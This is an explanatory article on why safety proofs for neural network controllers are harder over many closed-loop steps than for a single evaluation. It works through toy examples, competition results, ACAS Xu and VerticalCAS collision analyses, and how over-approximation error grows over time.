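# Why safety proofs for learned agents are harder over many steps than for a single network evaluation

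## One network evaluation and a sequence of them

Neural network verification is a branch of formal verification concerned with proving what a trained neural network can output. A proof covers every input in a region, whereas testing checks only a sample. Engineers want such proofs for networks in cars, aircraft, robots and power systems, where good trial results cannot rule out a rare but serious failure.

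Most networks in learned agents run many times in a row. A network that steers a car reads the car's position, turns the wheel, and then reads a new position that depends on how it turned the wheel. Proofs about a single run are now routine for many networks of moderate size, but proofs about a long sequence of runs are much harder. A correct proof about one run does not rule out a crash later in the sequence.

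### Proving something about a single run

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to each resulting number. The final layer usually omits the ReLU. Each ReLU is a neuron. The whole network is a piecewise linear function, meaning that as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

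Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with one input and two neurons:

π(x) = −0.5(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1)

The network π outputs 0.5 when x is below −1, −0.5x when x is between −1 and 1, and −0.5 when x is above 1. If x is a cart's position relative to a mark on the floor and π(x) is a push on the cart, the network is a controller, meaning the learned network that chooses an agent's action from its observation.

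A single-evaluation property is a statement about a network's output, from one run, for every input in a given region. The region is usually a box, meaning each input has a lower and an upper limit. One such property is "π(x) is negative for every x between 0.1 and 10." For an image classifier, the typical property is that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 does not alter the label. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes all of these as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F combines the network with the condition being checked. For the cart, F is −π.

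A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the property) or an inconclusive result, which does not mean that the network is unsafe. A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe, and complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Soundness is essential, but even a verifier that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound.

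The leading verifiers rest on linear bound propagation, which bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its input, layer by layer. The whole difficulty lies in the ReLU. Suppose that a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear already. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, its graph has a kink inside the range, and two straight lines have to enclose it:

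αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the kink, and a verifier can tune its slope α to make the final bound as tight as possible. Replacing the neurons with these lines, layer by layer, gives one linear function below the whole network and one above it. A linear function reaches its minimum and maximum over a box at corners, and the verifier can find those corners from the signs of the function's coefficients.

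On the box from 0.1 to 10, the neuron ReLU(x + 1) is always active and equals x + 1, which reduces the controller to π(x) = −0.5x + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1). The input of the remaining neuron runs from −0.9 to 9, so its output is at most the chord (x − 0.1)/1.1, and π(x) ≤ −0.5x + (x − 0.1)/2.2. This linear bound is −0.05 at x = 0.1 and −0.5 at x = 10, so it is negative throughout the box. A single pass therefore proves the property for every x in the box.

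One pass sometimes fails to prove a true property. For x between −2 and 2, π(x) stays above −0.6, since the output never drops below −0.5. But both neurons are now unstable, and the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.375(x + 2) + 0.5α(x − 1). The best slope is α = 0.75, which cancels x and gives a bound of −0.625. This is too low to prove the property, and it doesn't provide a counterexample either.

When the bounds cannot settle a problem, branch and bound splits it into smaller ones and bounds each again. Here, we can split the box at zero. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x + 1) is always active, and setting α = 1 on the other neuron gives a lower bound of −0.5. For x between −2 and 0, ReLU(x − 1) is always zero, and the chord on the other neuron gives π(x) ≥ −0.25x, which is never negative there. Both lower bounds are above −0.6, so the property holds on the whole box. A verifier can also split on a neuron,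 assuming in one branch that its input is positive and in the other that it is negative. This suits image classifiers, which have thousands of input dimensions, too many to split in half.

With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a box is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Checking is quick here because fixing which neurons are on and which are off leaves a linear program. The proof of hardness translates 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, into a question about a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark by Edoardo Manino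 that does this translation with a single hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v neurons, built from gadgets inspired by *Reluplex* (2017), an early solver for ReLU constraints by Guy Katz and colleagues.

One way to build such a network uses one neuron for each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its three parts), which is zero exactly when the clause is true. Two more neurons for each variable x form ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the endpoints, so requiring it to be zero forces x to be either true or false. Even a shallow network can therefore encode a hard puzzle. The networks that people train are usually easier to verify. Manino's formulas had up to 100 variables, and four verifiers in the 2026 competition settled all 100 of them.

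### How far single-evaluation proofs now reach

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verifiers since 2020, using common file formats and hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by returning a correct proof or a valid counterexample within that limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven ranked tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 regular instances, 1,493 of them with a proof. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

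The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 ranked tools, 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and 3,373 regular instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the regular instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, followed with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the regular benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

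| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimensions | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
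| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The overall share slightly overstates the field's performance, because almost a third of the regular instances are the small sentence classifiers in the top row. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. The image rows understate performance, because the people who proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks first removed the images that plain bound propagation could verify.

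A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance on the largest network in the table, where some of the properties let only one pixel vary, but left more than a third of the instances unsettled on transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Another tool, ACT, claimed to settle all 200 transformer instances. That claim should be treated with caution because the next best tool settled only 123, and the benchmark's proposers had removed images with known counterexamples, which makes the benchmark unlikely to expose a false proof.

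Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University provides a better estimate of how often verification fails on ordinary images. He ran α,β-CROWN on six classifiers trained for provable robustness, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time. For the worst network, 14% of tasks timed out.

A verifier's code can also be unsound even when its algorithm is sound on paper. In 2026 the judges counted one incorrect result against α,β-CROWN and 94 against NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, though this count includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

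### The network in a loop

The system that a controller acts on is the plant, and engineers describe it by equations for how its state changes. Controller and plant together make a closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, f represents the plant's equations, and w(t) is a disturbance, an unknown influence such as a gust of wind, which the analyst usually assumes is within a stated set W. A starting state and a sequence of disturbances determine a trajectory. A multi-step guarantee applies to every trajectory the agent can follow over a stated number of steps, or for unlimited time. That number of steps, or the corresponding length of time, is the horizon T.

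Verifiers analyze all trajectories at once using the reachable set, the set of all states the closed loop can be in at a given step after starting anywhere in an initial set I. The reachable set at step 0 is I. Applying f to every state in one reachable set, with every disturbance in W, gives the next. The exact sets soon have awkward shapes, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set but may include states that never occur. Li and colleagues do this with the same bounding engine that handles single networks. The engine computes a box containing every state the closed loop can reach in one step, and the procedure repeats for each later step. If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the unsafe states in the boxes.

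Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define safety for such systems through an avoid property and a reach property. The avoid property says that no trajectory ever enters a set of unsafe states A(t), which may change with time. The reach property says that every trajectory gets to a goal set G within the horizon. Written beside the single-evaluation property, with X for the input region and P for the demand on the output, they read:

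- Single evaluation: for all x in X, P(x, π(x)) holds.
- Avoid: for all x(0) in I, for all disturbances w(0), …, w(T−1) in W, and for all t up to T, x(t) lies outside A(t).
- Reach: for all x(0) in I there is a t up to T such that, for all disturbances in W, x(t) lies in G.

The reach property requires a single arrival time that works for all disturbances. An aircraft that always reaches its approach corridor, but at a time that depends on the wind, may fail this property. It would satisfy a weaker version that puts t last, which lets the arrival time vary with the disturbance.

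The single-evaluation claim covers one input at a time, from a region X that the user fixes in advance. In the avoid property, the network's possible inputs at step t form the reachable set at that step, which depends on everything the network output earlier. A single bad input refutes a single-evaluation claim, but refuting an avoid claim requires a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, so the search space gains dimensions with every step. P also constrains an action, while the avoid property constrains states, and facts about actions imply nothing about states without the plant's equations. A single-evaluation property can give a guarantee over many steps if F includes the plant and the property states that one step from anywhere in a set leads back into it, which makes the set an invariant set.

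Over a finite horizon, another approach is unrolling, which means writing several steps of the closed loop as one large computation and verifying that. Akinwande and colleagues build a graph that chains T copies of the controller and of the plant's equations, and takes the starting state and all the disturbances as inputs. An avoid claim then has the same logical form as a single-evaluation property, but it concerns a far larger function. Unrolling fifty steps with a 300-neuron controller gives 15,000 neurons, plus the nonlinear parts of the plant, each of which needs its own bounds. Akinwande and colleagues call scale the central obstacle, and write that state-of-the-art solvers for nonlinear closed loops do not yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

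### A controller that always pushes the right way

The two-neuron controller becomes part of a closed loop once it has a plant. Let the cart's position follow

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + π(x(t)),

with no disturbance. Left alone, this plant is unstable, and any distance from the mark grows by a fifth at every step, as if the cart stood on a ridge. The controller's job is to hold it near zero.

An obvious property to ask for is that the controller π pushes towards zero from every nonzero state. A three-line proof shows that it does. The output is −0.5 for x above 1 and −0.5x for x between 0 and 1, and negative x follows by symmetry, since π(−x) = −π(x).

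If the cart starts at x = 3, the plant moves it to 3.6 and the controller subtracts 0.5, leaving it at 3.1. The next two steps take it to 3.22 and then 3.364, and it never comes back, even though the controller pushes it in the right direction at every step.

The size of the push explains the failure. At a distance |x| from the mark, the plant adds 0.2|x| in one step, and the controller can take away at most 0.5. The two balance where 0.2|x| = 0.5, at |x| = 2.5. For any x above 1 the closed loop is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.5, and subtracting 2.5 from both sides gives

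x(t+1) − 2.5 = 1.2(x(t) − 2.5).

The gap between the state and 2.5 thus grows by a fifth at each step, on either side of 2.5. If the cart starts above 2.5, the state grows without bound. If it starts exactly at 2.5, it stays there. If it starts between 1 and 2.5, the state falls until it is at most 1, where the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) and the state converges to zero. Negative starts behave symmetrically, so the controller succeeds from every start strictly between −2.5 and 2.5 and from no others.

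Checking that |π(x)| > 0.2|x| for every nonzero x in the region of interest would have exposed the problem. This is still a single-evaluation property and is easy to check, but specifying it requires knowing the plant's growth rate, which does not appear in the network.

Whether a guarantee holds in this example also depends on the horizon. Suppose the cart falls off a ledge at a distance of 10. From x = 3, it is at 8.92 after 14 steps and at 10.20 after 15. From x = 2.51, just outside the safe range, it drifts slowly and doesn't pass the ledge until step 37. The guarantee "from any start within 2.51 of the mark, the cart stays on the floor" therefore holds for a horizon of 36 steps but not 37.

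## ACAS Xu: properties proved one advisory at a time, and collisions in the closed loop

The cart is a toy example, but the same kind of failure occurs in the networks that verification researchers have studied most. These networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is large for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

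Once a second, ACAS Xu selects one of five advisories for the ownship, the aircraft it is installed on. The options are a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and outputs a score for every advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

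In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues checked ten single-evaluation properties of these networks.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict is not the worst option | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 |
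| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict is not the best option | Proved on all 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Clear of conflict is not the best option | Proved on all 42 networks |
| 5 | Near intruder, approaching from the left | Strong right is best | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict is best | Proved |
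| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left is best | Violated |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is best | Proved |
| 10 | Far-away intruder | Clear of conflict is best | Proved |

Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and simulations had also revealed it.

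Computing time was a serious obstacle in 2017, when the 41 proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each. The same ten properties now make up the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark, which has a limit of 116 seconds per instance, according to Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in the benchmark, including property 7.

### Why the ten properties do not keep aircraft apart

Aircraft could still collide even if all ten properties held. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead on a nearly opposite heading, with a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. The two aircraft pass each other in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, they pass within 200 feet of each other whichever advisory the network selects. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance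 below 500 feet without vertical separation, so Property 3 applies too late to prevent one. Property 5 applies even later, to intruders 250 to 400 feet away at the same altitude, which is already a near mid-air collision.

The properties leave out the equations of motion, so proving them over wider input regions would still not establish collision avoidance. The system also chooses a new advisory every second, so a sensible turn may be followed by a harmful one. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved collision avoidance, and left that proof to future work.

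### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the closed loop. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The real system would have to cope with pilot delay, sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, but it should at least be safe without them.

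Their method rounds the state of the encounter before the network runs. All states in a small cell of positions, headings and speeds then produce the same network input, so running the network once on that input covers the whole cell. No bounds on the network are necessary, and its size and architecture hardly matter. The search then works backwards:

1. Cover every collision state with cells. By symmetry, the intruder can always sit at the origin, flying east. With cells 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, this takes 1,267,200 starting cases, including each possible last advisory and whether or not the aircraft are converging vertically.
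2. Pick a case, say one whose last advisory was weak right, and compute where the aircraft were a second earlier. The turn rate is constant within that second, which makes the equations of motion linear and this backward step exact.
3. Run the networks on every cell that overlaps those earlier states. Keep the cells where the output is weak right, and discard the rest, because from there the ownship would have done something else.
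4. Repeat from the remaining cells. If one of them lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, where the system's operating range ends, there is a path from a legitimate start to a collision. If every branch runs out of cells, the rounded system is safe.

A path found this way is guaranteed to be a collision only in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay its starting point on the original networks. They make the cells smaller and search again if the aircraft miss each other. They prove that this process eventually yields either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one. A safety proof does not carry over to the original networks, so an aircraft would need to have the rounding step installed for the proof to apply.

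The search usually found collisions in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, an ownship flying at 140 feet per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113. The network selects a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. With the same equations and starting point, a steady weak left turn begun at the same second avoids the collision and keeps the aircraft more than 2,500 feet apart.

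Bak and Tran find another encounter more worrying. A fast intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already clear of its path. If both aircraft flew straight on, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart. The network outputs "clear of conflict" for seven seconds and then selects a weak right turn, which takes the ownship back into the intruder's path. The aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

A third trace runs for more than two and a half minutes. The ownship turns gently left for 86 seconds, until the intruder is directly behind it. The angle in the network's input then jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have barely moved relative to each other. The output switches from weak left to strong right, and a near collision follows. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. A robustness proof for a small box of inputs on one side of the jump would not have covered the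 other side.

They publish four such traces, totaling 355 steps. None of the ten properties applies to any of those steps, because the speeds, headings or network always fall outside the property's conditions. All four collisions could therefore still have happened if all ten properties had been proved.

Random simulation is a poor substitute for this search. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were converging vertically, so most of those batches contained none. In 150 million simulations with vertical convergence, the ownship was never flying faster than 343 feet per second when it collided, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

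Bak and Tran also used the method to prove the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already proved a simplified horizontal system safe by computing forwards, with speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Their analysis took 227 hours of processor time. At those speeds, Bak and Tran used the backward method to prove the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, again with rounding.

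### The same networks with different pilots

VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, issues climb and descent advisories. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an annual comparison of tools for verifying closed loops. This version has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with 100 hidden neurons each. Every second, the network for the previous advisory takes as input the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and selects a new advisory.

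At the start, 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the ownship is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending towards its altitude. The ownship must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten steps. Under an advisory to climb at least 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot can choose an upward acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tools that took part assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together, rather than handling all the choices together.

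| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

The tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach agree on the middle column, and CORA and CROWN-Reach also agree on the last column. Every result took less than 0.4 seconds, so the difficulty here isn't computational.

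In the second row, both columns have the same networks and starting states, so any property of the networks alone holds in both or in neither. Yet the system is safe with one pilot and unsafe with the other. No set of such properties can therefore determine whether the system is safe without information about how the pilot responds.

The two steepest descents are weaker evidence against the networks, because no controller could pass them from every start in the range. At −28.5 feet per second, even a pilot who accelerates upwards at g/3 from the first second loses 35.5 feet in two seconds, which breaks the limit from every start. At −25.5, the same pilot loses 29.5 feet, which breaks the limit from the lowest starts. But the failure at −22.5 was avoidable, because a climb advisory followed by a stronger one would have kept the aircraft at least 101 feet apart, even with the weakest response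 the rules allow.

A falsified result in this benchmark does not mean a collision either, because the check covers only altitude, and at the tenth step the aircraft still have 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. Verifying −19.5 under both strategies also doesn't prove it safe for every mixture of choices. The "worst" pilot picks the worst acceleration one second at a time, but a different choice could change the next advisory and lead to a worse outcome later.

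### When per-step properties do add up

Proofs about single steps can combine into a multi-step guarantee if the conclusion of each step implies the premise of the next. Let S(0), S(1), …, S(T) be sets of states, with the initial set I inside S(0). Suppose that for every t from 0 to T−1:

for all x in S(t) and all w in W, f(x, π(x), w) lies in S(t+1).

Every trajectory then starts in S(0), moves to S(1), and so on up to S(T). If no S(t) overlaps the unsafe set A(t), the avoid property holds over the whole horizon. If a single set can serve as every S(t), it is an invariant set, and the guarantee has no time limit.

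The cart has such a set, the positions between −2 and 2. If the cart starts in this set, its next position lies between −1.9 and 1.9, so the same premise holds at the next step. The ten ACAS Xu properties do not chain in this way because their premises describe positions and speeds, while their conclusions describe only scores.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) defines properties for VerticalCAS whose guarantees carry over from one advisory to the next. An advisory is "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision afterwards by switching to the strongest available climb or descent. The property requires the network to select a safeable advisory whenever one exists. Following a safeable advisory for a second always leaves another one to select,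 so if the network satisfies the property, an encounter that starts with a safeable option never ends in a collision. The definition of "safeable" already accounts for the equations of motion, so a verifier for single evaluations can check the property.

The networks failed this test. Julian and colleagues divided the problem into 42,032 queries for the Reluplex solver, which took 11 hours on nine threads and found 3,957 counterexamples. These don't necessarily lead to collisions, because the queries slightly enlarge the unsafe regions to give them straight edges, and some of the inputs may never occur in flight. But each counterexample breaks the chain that the safety guarantee depends on.

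The hard part is finding suitable sets. The safeable regions came from an earlier analysis of aircraft motion, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, build on similar work to prove vertical collision avoidance for unlimited time. For most controllers, no such sets are available, so a verifier has to compute S(1), S(2) and the rest forwards from the initial set. Any unnecessary states it includes in one set become part of the premise for the next.

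## How the error in a proof grows from step to step

The excess in an over-approximation builds up when the verifier loses track of how each action depends on the state, when it encloses a set of states in a poorly fitting shape, and when the closed loop itself drives nearby states apart.

### Losing the link between state and action

A simple way to verify a closed loop is to alternate between two existing tools. A network verifier bounds the actions over the current set of states, and a reachability tool for the plant uses those bounds to compute the next set. According to *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023), the sets become loose after a few control steps, even when each tool is tight by itself.

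In the cart example, the next position near the mark is 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x, so a cart that starts within 0.1 of the mark is within 0.07 after one step.

Suppose a verifier bounds the state and the action separately. The state lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the action between −0.05 and 0.05, and both ranges are as tight as possible. The largest next state these ranges allow is 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.17. Reaching it would require the cart to be at 0.1 and receive a push of +0.05, but the controller pushes by +0.05 only when the cart is at −0.1.

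This error, called dependency loss, comes from treating two quantities that vary together as if they were independent. It multiplies the computed radius of the set by 1.7 per step, while the true radius shrinks by a factor of 0.7.

| Step | True radius | Radius from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.0700 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.0490 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.0343 | 0.491 |
| 4 | 0.0240 | 0.835 |
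| 5 | 0.0168 | 1.420 |
| 6 | 0.0118 | 2.204 |
| 7 | 0.0082 | 3.145 |

The growth slows slightly after step 5, because the push never exceeds 0.5. By step 7 the computed set is about 380 times too wide. It also contains positions beyond 2.5, from which the cart really would run away, so the proof would fail even if every later step were calculated exactly. At step 12 the set extends past the ledge at 10, so the verifier has to return "inconclusive" even though the cart is within 0.0014 of the mark.

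Ordinary arithmetic with ranges also produces bounds that are too wide. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, gives the example of eˣ − x for x between 0 and 1. The true values run from 1 to 1.72, but subtracting the range of x from the range of eˣ gives 0 to 2.72, almost four times as wide. Rump notes that this excess does not occur when each uncertain quantity appears only once in the expression. A feedback loop cannot meet that condition, because the state x appears twice in f(x, π(x), w), once directly and once through the network π.

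Losing the link between state and action is especially damaging for a controller that stabilizes its plant. Such a controller opposes the state, but without the link the proof must allow for equally large pushes in the wrong direction. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, criticize earlier methods for roughly this reason. Those methods applied both extreme actions at every state, although a real controller would almost never produce both. For the cart, keeping the action as a function of the state, −0.5x, recovers 0.7x exactly. Newer tools do some version of this.

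### Enclosing a turning set in a box

Error can also build up without any network. For example, a plant with two state variables might rotate the state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. If the state starts anywhere in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, then after one step it lies in a diamond whose corners are on the axes, √2 from the origin. The smallest axis-aligned box containing this diamond runs from −√2 to √2 in both variables, so it has twice the area of the original square.

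The verifier then turns this larger box and encloses it in another box. Each step multiplies the width by √2, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area. The true set stays the same size and coincides with the original square after every second turn.

This is the wrapping effect. Every box in the example is the smallest possible for the set it encloses, so a verifier with perfect bounds for each step would still end with a box 32 times too wide. In the diamond, one variable can be large only when the other is close to zero, and a box cannot represent that constraint. Neumaier's *Taylor forms* (2002) therefore treats wrapping as a special form of dependence.

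The wrapping effect is much older than neural network verification. Ramon Moore encountered it in the 1960s while developing interval methods that compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. Neumaier traces those methods to Moore's doctoral thesis of 1962. Papers on neural network controllers often cite Neumaier's chapter on the wrapping effect in *Validation Numerics* (1993), but they tend to use the term broadly. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the looseness that comes from combining separate tools, which is largely dependency loss. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, apply it to any over-approximation error that accumulates over time.

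Neumaier derives the growth rate for any plant that multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A. At every step, boxing multiplies the half-widths of the box by |A|, the matrix A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. In the long run, the box grows at each step by a factor equal to the spectral radius of |A|, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For a rotation by an angle α of up to 90 degrees, this factor is cos α + sin α.

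Shorter time steps make the box grow more, although they usually make a simulation more accurate. Eight turns of 45 degrees complete a full circle and widen the box by a factor of 16. If the verifier covers the same circle in 360 turns of one degree, each turn widens the box by only 1.7%, but together they widen it by a factor of about 480.

Starting from a tiny set doesn't help for long either. Rump considers the same 45-degree turn with an initial error only from computer rounding. After 100 turns, the bound on this error has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so a bound that started in the sixteenth decimal place has reached the first. (Rump gives the factor as 10¹⁶, which is slightly too high.)

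### How the dynamics amplify earlier errors

Even if a verifier added the same small error at every step, the total would depend on what the closed loop does to the errors already present. Three quantities describe this:

- e(t) is the excess at step t, meaning the greatest distance from any state in the over-approximation to the nearest state that the closed loop can really reach.
- ε is the most that the verifier's own approximations add in one step.
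- L is a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. Two states that are a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one step later, if the disturbance is the same.

Take any state y in the over-approximation at step t+1. It lies within ε of a state that the closed loop reaches in one step from some z in the previous over-approximation. That z lies within e(t) of a truly reachable state x. One step of the closed loop takes z and x to states at most L·e(t) apart, and the successor of x is truly reachable. Adding the two distances gives

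e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

If the initial set is exact, e(0) = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives e(1) ≤ ε, then e(2) ≤ ε(1 + L), then e(3) ≤ ε(1 + L + L²). The geometric series adds up to

e(T) ≤ ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1),

or to Tε when L = 1. The next table shows this limit for ε = 0.01.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
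| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

After ten steps the three rows are still close together, but after fifty the limit for L = 1.1 is more than a hundred times the limit for L = 0.9. When L is below 1, the closed loop is a contraction, and the excess does not exceed ε/(1 − L) over any horizon. This is one reason to train controllers that make the loop contract.

For L = 1.1, halving the single-step bound ε extends the horizon by only about seven steps once the excess is growing at its full rate. Keeping the limit below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.00009 for 50 steps and 0.0000007 for 100.

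These figures are upper limits, and the actual excess can be much smaller. L describes the pair of states that separate fastest, and most pairs may behave better. A verifier can also overestimate L itself. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound for a control step of length δ:

L ≤ (1 + LᵤLₙδ)·exp(Lₓδ).

Here Lₓ and Lᵤ limit how strongly the plant's rate of change responds to the state and to the action, and Lₙ is the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound is never below 1, even if the controller stabilizes the plant, because it adds sensitivities regardless of sign. The same reasoning applied to the cart gives 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 instead of 0.7, another case of dependency loss. Zhang and colleagues use the bound to prove that a finite constant exists, but their tool uses smaller constants estimated for parts of the initial set.

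### Wider sets loosen the network's bounds

Treating ε as constant is optimistic, because a verifier's bounds on a network get looser as the input region grows. If a neuron's input runs from −r to r, the upper line over its ReLU is as much as r/2 too high. Doubling the range doubles that gap. Wider ranges also make more neurons unstable, and each newly unstable neuron adds error.

On the region |x| ≤ 1, both neurons of the cart's controller are stable, and linear bound propagation finds the controller's true minimum of −0.5. The single-pass bound loosens as the region widens, from −0.625 for |x| ≤ 2 to −0.83 for |x| ≤ 3 and −2.5 for |x| ≤ 10. In a closed loop, the user can't choose a small region, because the previous step determines the region.

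If the fresh error is proportional to the radius r of the current set, say ε = c·r, then the next radius is at most (L + c)·r. So if c is above 0.1, the bounds can grow even for a closed loop that shrinks distances by 10% at each step. In the earlier cart example, L is 0.7 and dependency loss adds 1, which gives the factor of 1.7. In the turning square example, L is 1 and boxing adds 0.41.

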